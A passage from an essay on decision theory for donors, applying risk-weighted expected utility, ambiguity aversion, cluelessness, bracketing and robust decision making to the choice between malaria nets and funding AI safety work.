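Here p is the probability of the high outcome, and r is the donor's *risk function*, which converts a probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. A risk-averse donor's function gives weights lower than p. With r(p) = p², for example, improbable good outcomes lose most of their weight.

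Suppose this donor can save 10 people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The certain option scores 10, and the gamble scores:

0 + 0.01² × 1,200 = 0.12

Under this risk function the gamble would have to save 100,000 people to draw level with the certain option.

With more than two outcomes, the donor starts with the value of the worst one and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least the better outcome. In Buchak's example, a day at the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. Its expected value is 4, but with r(p) = p² its risk-weighted value is 2 + 0.8² × 1 + 0.4² × 3 = 3.12.

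The best-known reason to take such functions seriously is a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing money makes both choices maximise expected utility, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. The function p² produces both choices if, for example, the value of money is proportional to its square root. A defender of expected utility can reply that most people are making a mistake.

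Risk aversion of this kind raises the size of the prize needed to beat a sure good, but it doesn't eliminate fanaticism. Since p² is above zero whenever p is, a large enough prize still beats any sure good, unless value has a ceiling. At odds of one in a billion, a gamble has to save more than 10²¹ people to beat saving 1,000 for certain, compared with more than 10¹² for a risk-neutral donor.

### Risk aversion about the world

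The gamble on 1,200 lives scored poorly because the donor applied the formula to the gift's own effect. The donor could instead apply it to the outcome for the whole world. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. If survival counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, the world scores 0.9² = 0.81 without the programme and 0.91² = 0.828 with it. The gain of 0.018 is 1.8 times the 0.01 a risk-neutral donor would calculate.

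With this risk function, the multiplier for a small programme is about twice the chance of survival, so it is 1.9 if the risk is 5% and 1 if the risk is 50%. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, the multiplier is below 1. Risk aversion about the world therefore strengthens the case for AI safety most for people who think the danger is real but catastrophe is unlikely.

Buchak compares three kinds of programme in a world that might turn out terribly (worth −100), normally (0) or wonderfully (100). A steady programme, such as malaria nets, does a little good for certain. Existential insurance, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of the terrible outcome. An existential lottery ticket, such as a project to settle Mars, raises the chance of the wonderful one. Buchak sizes each programme to add about 1 in expectation. The table adds the assumption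 that the terrible and wonderful outcomes each start with a 5% probability, and uses r(p) = p².

| Programme | What it does | Gain in expected value | Gain for a risk-averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady programme | Adds 1.1 if the world turns out normally | 1 | 1.0 |
| Existential insurance | Cuts the chance of the terrible outcome to 4% | 1 | 1.9 |
| Existential lottery ticket | Raises the chance of the wonderful outcome to 6% | 1 | 0.1 |

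A risk-averse donor prefers the insurance, and a risk-seeking donor prefers the lottery ticket. Neither ranks the steady programme first, which Buchak calls surprising. Caution about how the world goes is a reason to buy insurance, though many people think of nets as the cautious choice.

The ranking holds only if the programmes are equally good on average, which real programmes are not. It also assumes that the terrible outcome is far worse than a normal world, which already includes people who live in poverty and die early. Extreme caution can also reverse the ranking. Someone who judges programmes only by their worst possible outcome sees no value in making that outcome less likely, unless the programme rules it out completely. They would prefer a programme that makes even the doomed world a little better, for example by improving health in the meantime.

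### Could caution recommend extinction?

Whether AI safety resembles insurance or a lottery ticket depends on what would follow if humanity survived. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, treats survival as a gamble because a long future could contain enormous happiness or enormous misery. The model has four futures, valued in years of very happy life. The last column of the table gives the weight of each future under r(p) = p^1.5, which Pettigrew considers a moderate degree of risk aversion. A birdwatcher this risk-averse would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species about as highly as a certainty of seeing 35.

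| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion miserable years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a large gift lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion. For a risk-neutral donor, the gift is worth about a billion years of very happy life, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. For a risk-averse donor, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so raising the chances of both makes things worse. The risk-averse formula therefore ranks an imaginary charity that works towards a painless end of humanity first, doing nothing second, and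 preventing extinction last.

Pettigrew's ranking stays the same for any starting probability of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. With these numbers, it flips at an exponent of about 1.4. Even at 1.5, preventing extinction comes out ahead again if the chance of a billion miserable years is below about one in 24 million, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish that from one in 10 million. Giving extra value to art, science and other achievements also reverses the ranking if it makes the happy future two or three times as good.

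Improving the future can matter more than ensuring that there is one. If the gift also makes a good future more likely, given that there is a future, a small improvement is enough for a donor with a risk-aversion exponent of 1.5 to support it again, but a more risk-averse donor needs a much larger one. Some AI safety work may make a good future more likely, since one way the future could go badly is for AI systems or their owners to permanently oppress everyone else.

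Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction and admits not knowing what to conclude. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of the premises, such as the risk function or the view that the value of the world is its total happiness minus its total misery. The problem largely disappears for a donor who counts only people alive now, since almost all of the 10¹⁹ life-years on either side belong to people not yet born.

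### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew argues that risk aversion matters even for a risk-neutral donor, because the donor's choice affects other people. In his example, the leader of a roped group of eight hikers must decide, without time to consult them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that anyone who might harm others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so everybody would have to choose cautiously on their behalf. Buchak had defended the stricter principle that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one.

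Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respecting other people's risk attitudes does not lead to Pettigrew's conclusion. Suppose two people, both with the risk function p², each have a well-being of 5, and we could toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. The total is 10 if we leave them alone and 11 if we toss the coin, whichever way it lands. Anyone who applies a risk function to total well-being, as Pettigrew does, would therefore toss the coin. But each person values the toss at only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75, compared with 5 for being left alone, so both would ask us not to do it.

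To respect people's attitudes to risk, we would have to score the gamble separately for each person and then add up the scores. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by how good the outcomes are, can't use this method, because it sometimes picks an option that is certain to produce less total well-being. Pettigrew considered a similar case and answered that any plausible way of maximising total well-being will sometimes go against what everyone affected prefers. Mogensen accepts this, but objects that a method that overrules people's attitudes to risk cannot be justified by respect for those attitudes.

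Scoring each person separately also fails when our choice affects who will exist, as it does with extinction. Somebody who exists in only some of the possible futures has no level of well-being in the others, so the formula can't be applied. Mogensen tries to fix this by scoring each possible population first and then combining the scores. In one example, two options differ only in that the second adds a person with a life worth living in one of three possible outcomes. The revised method scores the second option lower, at 4.55 compared with 6.67, which is hard to believe.

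Mogensen's reply works well against the claim that risk-neutral donors have to adopt the caution of future generations, but Pettigrew's calculation still applies to donors who are themselves risk-averse about the world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, object to more of the argument. They dispute that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all, and argue that we should not work to hasten extinction even if a good deal of risk aversion is justified. They also appeal to the non-identity problem, which is that our choices determine which people will exist, so it is unclear how someone could complain about a risk without which they would never have been born.

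### Risk in one's own effect

Donors who call themselves risk-averse often have difference-making risk aversion in mind instead, which applies the risk function to the gift's own effect.

The table applies r(p) = p² in both ways to the earlier example, in which $1 billion lowers the risk by one basis point. It assumes that the risk starts at 5%, that only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, and that $5,000 spent on nets saves one life for certain. Each figure is the number of lives saved for certain that would be worth as much.

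| Money | Nets | AI safety, with risk aversion about the world | AI safety, with difference-making risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.000000002 |
| $1 billion | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 83 |
| $20 billion | 4 million | 32 million | 33,000 |

With the same facts and the same risk function, a donor of $5,000 prefers AI safety by eight to one if they are averse to risk in how the world turns out, but prefers nets by about 500 million to one if they are averse to risk in how much difference their gift makes. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on whether the second attitude, difference-making risk aversion, is sensible.

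Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this desire is incompatible with pure benevolence, which they understand as preferring whatever makes the world better. They begin with a person who jumps into a pond to be the one who saves a drowning child, although a better swimmer is about to do it. Few people would defend that motive. A more reasonable donor cares about how much better things go because of the gift, whoever does the rescuing, but Greaves and colleagues think this motive also conflicts with benevolence when the donor is risk averse.

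In a version of their main example, the world contains 10 units of good if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. A donor can choose between two gifts:

| | Heads | Tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 | |
| Gift A | 20 | 10 | 10 for certain |
| Gift B | 10 | 24 | 0 or 24 |

With r(p) = p², gift A scores 10 and gift B scores 0.25 × 24 = 6, so a donor averse to risk in their own effect chooses A. But the world has an even chance of ending up at 10 or 20 with A, and at 10 or 24 with B. B therefore stochastically dominates A, and it is hard to see how someone who cares only about the world could choose A. B helps when the world would otherwise be at its worst, as catastrophe prevention does. The donor gives B no credit for this because they consider only the difference their gift makes, not how the world would fare without it.

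In another of their examples, two donors each choose between a safe gift that saves 1.5 lives and a risky one that has an equal chance of saving 4 lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky gifts will succeed. With the same risk function, a risky gift scores 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is less than 1.5, so both donors choose the safe gift and together save 3 people. If both had chosen the risky gift, they would have saved 4 for certain.

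Well-meaning people with no such aversion can also end up with a poor joint result, as when two friends go to different restaurants because each guessed wrong about the other. Greaves and colleagues argue that the friends do badly because of a false belief, whereas the two donors can know all the facts, want the same thing, and still do worse than they could have. They grant that the argument isn't conclusive, because two donors who care only about the world, but are risk-averse to different degrees, can also bring about a result that is certainly worse than another they could have had.

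The two-donor example also fits AI safety less well than the coin example. Risky gifts to AI safety are not linked in a way that guarantees half of them succeed. On the assumptions in the table, even $20 billion has only a one in 500 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Donors who are averse to risk in what they achieve together, rather than separately, avoid the two donors' trap and still prefer nets by about 120 to one. Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only some people. They suspect that if it includes everyone whose actions affect the outcome, the donor will end up caring simply about how the world goes.

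Many people might still prefer bed nets after hearing these arguments. Greaves and colleagues suspect that such donors want their own lives to have been meaningful, and that saving hundreds of children would give them this while a failed attempt to prevent extinction would not. They find this motive understandable but doubt that it is coherent for a donor who thinks a meaningful life is one spent helping others. A donor can accept this explanation and be content with the choice, as long as they don't claim that it does the most good.

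### Unknown chances

A risk function takes a probability as an input, and for AI safety that probability is in doubt. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated how people react to unknown probabilities with two urns. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball from one urn, and wins $100 if the colours match. Many people prefer the urn with known proportions whichever colour they have to bet on. Expected utility theory can't explain this, because someone who thinks red is less than 50% likely in the unknown urn should want to bet on black there.

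One way to represent this is with imprecise credences, a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function in the set gives the option an expected value. Under *maxmin expected utility*, the donor ranks options by the lowest of these values. A milder rule mixes the lowest and the highest:

value = w × lowest + (1 − w) × highest

Maxmin sets w at 1. Someone with w at one half is neutral, and anyone above that is ambiguity-averse.

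Suppose a gift will save 1,200 people if it works, and its chance of working is between 0 and 2%. Its expected value is then between 0 and 24 lives. The alternative saves 10 people for certain. Maxmin counts only the worst case, so the gift scores 0 and the donor would rather save even one person for certain. If the donor instead gives the worst case a weight of w and the best case the remaining weight, the gift scores 6 when w is three quarters and 12 when w is one half. The donor switches to the certain option when w rises above 0.58.

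The *smooth model*, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, uses the whole range of success chances, not only its ends. The donor assigns a probability to each chance, works out the gift's expected value at each one, and averages a curved function of those values instead of the values themselves. If every chance from 0 to 2% is equally likely and the function is the square root, the average is 3.27, which is the square root of 10.7. The gift is then worth as much as saving 10.7 lives for certain, and narrowly beats the alternative. If the function is the logarithm, which bends more sharply at the low end, the gift is worth 8.8 and loses.

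Each model has a weakness under deep uncertainty. Maxmin depends entirely on where the donor's range ends. If the range ran from 0.9% to 2%, the gift would score 10.8 and the donor would choose it, but the evidence seldom justifies a lower limit of 0.9% rather than 0. The smooth model is less sensitive to the limits, but it requires a probability for every possible probability, and a donor who had those could average them. Averaging them without the curve gives 12, as before, so the curve reflects a distaste for not knowing and adds no information. Some people consider that distaste reasonable, and others consider it a mistake.

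In Buchak's comparison of programmes, ambiguity can put the steady programme first. If the insurance lowers the chance of the terrible outcome by anywhere from 0 to 2 percentage points, a risk-neutral donor with any ambiguity aversion prefers the steady programme. For this donor, the same ambiguity counts equally against the lottery ticket, because expected value counts a given good the same whether it is added to bad outcomes or excellent ones.

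Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion therefore have opposite effects for donors to catastrophe prevention, and the recommendation depends on which is stronger. With the 5% starting probabilities and r(p) = p², the insurance is worth between 0 and 3.84, compared with 1.0 for the steady programme. A donor averse to both would still buy the insurance unless w were above 0.74.

### Where the ambiguity lies

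Those calculations treat the chance of catastrophe as known and the programme's effect as unknown. With AI, both are unknown, and the two uncertainties affect a cautious donor differently. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 20%, and a programme removes between 5% and 15% of that risk. The midpoints are 10.5% and 10%, so if the two are unrelated, a donor who averages over the possibilities expects the risk to fall by 1.05 percentage points.

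The table applies maxmin. The middle column is for a donor who cares about how the world turns out, and compares the highest possible risk with and without the programme. The last column is for a donor who cares about their own effect, and gives the smallest reduction in risk the programme might cause. Both are in percentage points.

| What the donor doesn't know | Fall in the highest possible risk | Smallest possible fall |
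|---|---|---|
| Neither (both at the midpoint) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| The size of the risk | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| The share removed | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.05 |

For a donor who cares about the world, not knowing the size of the risk nearly doubles the value of the programme. Maxmin uses the worst case for the risk, 20%, which is also where the programme removes the most risk. Not knowing whether the programme works halves its value. These two effects almost cancel in this example, but they won't in general. If the programme might do nothing, its value under maxmin is zero, however large the risk.

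A donor who cares about their own effect has no such reason to favour the programme. If the risk might be only 1%, the programme might have almost no risk to remove, so uncertainty about the risk also counts against the programme. Greaves and colleagues argue that the size of extinction risk is already very ambiguous, and that there is no particular reason to think that work on it makes the world's prospects more ambiguous rather than less. The common argument that ambiguity aversion favours nets therefore assumes that the donor cares about ambiguity in their own effect. Even then, nets have an advantage only if the donor ignores the nets' effects over centuries, which are also unknown.

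Greaves and colleagues also find that ambiguity aversion about one's own effect can make donors jointly worse off. In their example, two donors each choose one of Ellsberg's urns, and one ball is drawn from each urn. The first donor wins if the ball from their urn is black, and the second wins if the ball from theirs is red. A win saves 10 people with the known urn, which is half black and half red, and 10.5 with the unknown one. If the share of either colour in the unknown urn might be as low as 40%, a bet on it is worth 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2 under maxmin, compared with 5 for the known urn. Both donors therefore choose the known urn, and since exactly one of them must win, they save 10 people. If both had chosen the unknown urn, they would have saved 10.5 for certain. But unlike difference-making risk aversion, this attitude needn't lead a single donor to choose a stochastically dominated option.

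### Splitting the gift

Expected value gives a small donor no reason to divide a gift. If each dollar does as much good as the last, the donor should give everything to the charity with the higher expected value, and if two charities tie, any split is equally good. Buchak shows that risk aversion can change this. Suppose a donor has $200, and each $100 given to either of two charities will do 1 or 2 units of good with equal probability. Every split has an expected value of 3. With r(p) = p², the options score:

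Everything to one charity: 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5

Half to each, if their successes are unrelated: 2 + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.625

Half to each, if exactly one will succeed: 3

Splitting a donation between two charities has no benefit if they would always succeed or fail together. It helps most when they rely on opposite assumptions, as two research programmes with rival theories of a disease's cause do. Because splitting is strictly better in that case, it can remain better even if one charity has a slightly lower expected value. AI safety projects that rely on rival views of where the danger comes from would be good candidates for splitting.

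A similar result holds for ambiguity, but it depends on whether the possible probabilities are linked. Suppose each charity's chance of doing 2 units per $100 is either 25% or 75%. Under maxmin, giving everything to one charity is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. If the donor knows that one chance must be 25% and the other 75%, splitting is worth exactly 3. If both chances could be 25%, splitting is also worth 2.5.

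Splitting between nets and AI safety is harder to defend on these grounds. Buchak notes that if one charity's results vary far more than the other's, a risk-averse donor may prefer to give everything to the one that varies less. This applies to a donor who is averse to risk in their own effect, because for them each dollar moved from nets to AI safety loses nearly all its value. A donor who is risk-averse about the world may also have no reason to split, because Buchak's argument for splitting assumes that nothing else in the world is uncertain. If one of the charities insures against a danger that already exists, this donor should give everything to that charity. If the rest of the world is so uncertain that giving everything to the charity with the higher expected value stochastically dominates any split, as in Tarsney's results, the donor should do that instead.

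A risk-averse donor who wants charitable giving as a whole to be well hedged should also consider how other donors divide their gifts. If those gifts already favour one of two equally promising charities by more than $200, Buchak's donor should give the whole $200 to the other one.

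## What can be decided when even the direction of an effect is unknown?

A donor may be confident that a gift will do some good without knowing how much, but over centuries its overall effect could be good or bad. A child who survives because of a bed net may have descendants who cure diseases or start wars, and AI safety research may prevent a catastrophe or help companies cause one sooner. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*.

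### Which unknown effects matter?

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) begins with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when they meet and eventually which children they conceive. Everything those children do is then partly a result of the decision to help. Later events might cancel such effects, as in Tarsney's model, but otherwise they spread. They are also unlikely to balance out. If each effect is independently as likely to add one unit of good as to remove one, the total will differ from zero by an average of about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

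So nobody can know that helping the old lady makes the world better in the long run. Greaves argues that this needn't trouble anyone deciding what to do. For any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator next century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. We should give the two stories the same probability, so they don't change the difference in expected value between helping and walking past. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

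The reply assumes that we should give two possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The philosopher James Lenman rejects that principle, which can give contradictory probabilities. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into red and not red makes red 50% likely, while dividing them into ten colours makes it 10% likely. Greaves answers that the principle still works when the possibilities match exactly, like the two sides of an unfamiliar coin. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and harder cases fails, which would leave even ordinary acts in doubt.

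The harder cases are those of complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to expect one option to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's main example is the effect of bed nets on population size. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites some studies in which lower birth rates cancel out the lives saved and others in which they don't. Even if we knew the effect on population, we wouldn't know whether to welcome it, since more people may mean more inventions but also more strain on water, land and wild species. The arguments that the world has too many people are of a different kind from the arguments that it has too few, so we have no reason to treat them as equally strong. Foreign money for nets might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

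The direction of AI safety work's effect on risk is also uncertain. Safety researchers helped develop the practice of training models on human ratings, which made chatbots easier to control but also easier to sell, and sales pay for more powerful models. Reassuring test results might make governments complacent, or a visible field of worried researchers might make them more careful. All of these effects are plausible, and nobody has measured whether they raise or lower risk overall.

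Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is, because everyday decisions have the same structure. People choose careers, have children and vote on taxes with good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and most are not paralysed. Donors who feel paralysed may be making a mistake, or the feeling may have some other source.

### The maximality rule

An orthodox decision theorist would tell the donor to assign a probability to each possibility and maximise expected value. If any such probability would be arbitrary, the donor can use imprecise credences, represented by a set of probability functions, but then needs a rule for choosing. The *maximality rule* excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every probability function in the set.

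Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate this with invented numbers. A donor can save a child from malaria, which is worth 10, or give to Make-A-Wish, an American charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children, which is worth 1. Future generations get −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor buys nets. The expected values are:

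Make-A-Wish: 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6

Nets: from 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 15 down to 10 + 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 100 = −60

Nets are better if the chance of running out is below 36%, and the wish is better if it is above. Neither option is better on every probability function, so the donor may choose either.

Mogensen argues that real donors are in this position. The argument has four steps:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between two gifts comes from their effects over the long run.
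2. Our evidence about those effects is too poor for precise probabilities, so a reasonable donor has a set of probability functions.
3. The set is wide enough to include at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more good than nets.
4. Under the maximality rule, a donor who cares only about doing the most good therefore needn't prefer nets.

The first step matters most to someone who counts future people. If humanity would otherwise have 100 trillion descendants, a gift that saves one child does more harm than good if it also raises the chance of extinction by more than one in 100 trillion. No study of malaria could detect or exclude an effect that small. Mogensen expects the same result for other charities that GiveWell recommends. He also doubts that donors would be required to fund work on extinction risk, including AI, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate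 aim. A donor who accepts the whole argument is permitted to give the $5,000 to nets, AI safety or Make-A-Wish.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. He says he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

### Is the rule too permissive?

The third step rests on intuition, as Mogensen admits, because nobody has a worked-out theory of how wide a set of probabilities should be. A donor could reject this step if they think nets have only small effects on extinction risk, which are as likely to be good as bad.

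The maximality rule can also let someone pass up a certain gain. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets on an event whose chance lies, say, between 10% and 80%. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in the range, so someone who considers them one at a time may decline both. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem if the person plans ahead, but Mogensen thinks rationality can't require such pessimism.

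Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that a single extreme probability function can determine the verdict. If a thousand functions favour nets and one favours Make-A-Wish, the donor may choose either. Vinding would rather measure how strongly the set favours one option. One proposed formula divides the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For the invented numbers above, nets have a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, so the formula favours the wish by 28.5 ÷ 37.5 = 0.76. This result depends on the ends of the range, which were the least certain part.

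The maximality rule can also permit an option that isn't best on any probability function. Suppose a donor has two such functions. The first gift saves 10 lives on one function and none on the other, the second gift does the reverse, and the third saves 4 on both. Neither of the first two beats the third on both functions, so the donor may choose the third. But tossing a coin between the first two saves 5 lives in expectation on both functions, which is better than the third gift. Thornley (2026), in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, uses this result to argue that donors can rule out many options even when they are deeply uncertain. The remaining options are each best on at least one function. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, finds the argument neat but thinks that being best on one function is weak support for an option, since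 the same option may do terribly on another.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026) reaches a more sweeping conclusion in *Cluelessness*, a summary with the same title as Greaves's paper. He is concerned with *unawareness*, meaning that many consequences of our actions have never occurred to us and we can describe others only vaguely. He argues that a donor who prefers one gift to another for impartial reasons needs grounds to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would agree, and that a best guess is no substitute for such grounds. He thinks our understanding is too vague to provide them for any two actions, partly because researchers keep discovering considerations that make good projects look harmful.

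DiGiovanni's *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) describes an AI safety project whose overall effect is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others. If every choice between actions is this uncertain, concern for everyone's welfare gives a donor no reason to prefer any action to any other, not even fighting malaria to spreading it. Rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion could still guide the donor.

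Critics reply that if we know nothing about the consequences we have missed, we should expect the good and bad ones to cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which side is larger doesn't make them exactly equal, and that any new discovery would upset the balance. Others say that we make ordinary decisions sensibly even though they also have consequences nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni responds that we understand ordinary decisions much better and have a record of success in them, but have no such record for effects on the whole future.

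*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats the problem as one of fragile estimates, which a little more evidence could change a great deal. According to DiGiovanni's summary, Lewis also argues that people who commit to single estimates decide better in practice, and that hunches only slightly better than chance are enough to rank two gifts. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone has evidence that hunches about the far future are better than chance. Lewis's argument seems strongest where donors can check some results, as with bed nets. Neither side has a track record to cite for hunches about the far future.

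The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument in the summer of 2026. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it received 76 essays and that Thornley's won first place, but that none significantly changed the judges' minds. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had helped build the case that the essays criticized.

### Setting the unknown effects aside

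Many people respond to these arguments by saying we should act on the effects we understand and ignore the rest. Kollin and colleagues call this *bracketing* and work out two versions of it.

In the bottom-up version, the donor asks whether one option is clearly better for each affected person or group, sets aside those for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the nets example, this leaves out future generations, so the donor compares 10 for the child with malaria to 1 for the child with a wish, and buys nets.

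This version can lead a donor to choose an option that is certain to do less good overall. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of good for certain, plus 10 to Ben if a coin lands heads or 10 to Cara if it lands tails. Option B gives 20 to Cara on heads or 20 to Ben on tails. Nobody knows anything about how the coin is weighted. It is unclear which option is better for Ben and which is better for Cara, so the donor ignores the effects on both of them and chooses A for Ann's sake. But B produces 20 units in total and A produces 11, however the coin lands.

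In the top-down version, the donor looks for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better overall. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the donor chooses B. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay that came joint second in the competition, defends the bottom-up version. On this view, reasons to do good come from individual people, and Ann is the only person with a clear complaint about either option.

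Both versions can rank options in a circle, so a donor could again make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the donor plan the whole sequence of choices and first discard any plan that is clearly worse overall than another.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits, because we are usually more clueless about the far future. Greaves and MacAskill claimed that, on every reasonable probability function, AI safety spending can be expected to save more than 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that well-meant efforts might often backfire. Research on dangerous germs could help someone make a weapon, and warnings about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas. Even if Greaves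 and MacAskill are right, their claim would show that AI safety does some good on every reasonable function, but not that it saves more lives per dollar than bed nets.

Bracketing out the far future doesn't settle the choice in favour of nets either. A commenter on the forum post about *Bracketing Cluelessness* points out that AI might soon kill the people who receive the nets. The estimates of roughly $240 to $12,000 per life for AI safety are therefore still relevant to a donor who counts only people alive today. The choice then depends on whether the donor is also clueless about how AI safety work affects those people. If the work seems about as likely to speed up a disaster as to prevent one, the donor should bracket out that effect too and buy nets. If it seems clearly more likely to help than to harm, the effect stays in the comparison, and AI safety may well be the better choice.

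DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, is pessimistic that even the best version of bracketing will give much guidance. Bed nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so the donor may reach clear but conflicting verdicts about individuals and have no way to combine them.

### Planning for many futures

Engineers and planners often have to act while experts disagree about probabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method for this called *robust decision making*, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for uncertain rainfall and demand. The method works roughly as follows:

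1. The planners list their options, the things they don't know, and what they want to achieve.
2. They use a computer model to see how each option performs in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, each of which combines different assumptions.
3. They look for options that perform acceptably in most scenarios, and for the conditions under which each option fails.
4. They change the options to remove the worst failures and run the model again.

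Planners may bring in probabilities at the end, by asking how likely the failures would have to be to change the decision.

One common way to judge an option is to set a standard and count the scenarios in which the option meets it. Another is to measure its *regret*, the gap between its score in a scenario and the best score any option would have had there. Under *minimax regret*, a planner chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under the older *maximin* rule, a planner chooses the option whose worst score is highest.

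Here is how the rules apply to nets and an invented AI programme:

| Option | AI programme works | AI programme does nothing | AI programme backfires | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| AI programme | 100 | 0 | −50 | −50 | 55 |

The donor picks nets under maximin but the AI programme under minimax regret, because missing a success worth 100 is worse than causing a loss of 50 when nets would have gained 5. Counting acceptable results can also favour either option, depending on the standard. If the standard is to do no harm, nets meet it in all three scenarios and the AI programme in two, but only the AI programme ever scores at least 50.

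None of these rules uses the chance that each scenario happens. The programme has the higher expected value if 100 times its chance of working, minus 50 times its chance of backfiring, is more than 5. When both chances are 10%, the two options tie. If each chance could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the programme's expected value is between −10 and 27.5, so the maximality rule permits either choice.

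A donor can come closer to RAND's approach by varying the estimates of AI risk and of what money achieves. The next table shows the expected number of people alive today that a $5,000 gift to AI risk reduction would save, compared with about one if the gift went to nets.

| Effect of $1 billion on the risk | Risk of 0.38% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 1% of it | 1.6 | 4 | 21 | 104 |
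| Removes 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| Removes 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 0.1% | −0.2 | −0.4 | −2 | −10 |

AI safety matches or beats nets in seven of the 20 scenarios, but that doesn't mean it has a 35% chance of doing so, because the count depends on which scenarios the table includes. It is more informative that AI safety always beats nets if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and never does if the money has no effect or does harm. A planner would therefore look for gifts that are unlikely to fall in the bottom two rows, such as research that does little to help make AI more powerful.

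The largest regret from choosing nets is 103 lives, and from AI safety 11, so a donor who minimises the largest regret should fund AI safety. If the table also had a row in which $1 billion adds 1% to the risk, the largest regret from AI safety would be 105 lives, and the donor should buy nets. The rule's recommendation therefore depends almost entirely on the most extreme scenarios that someone chose to include.

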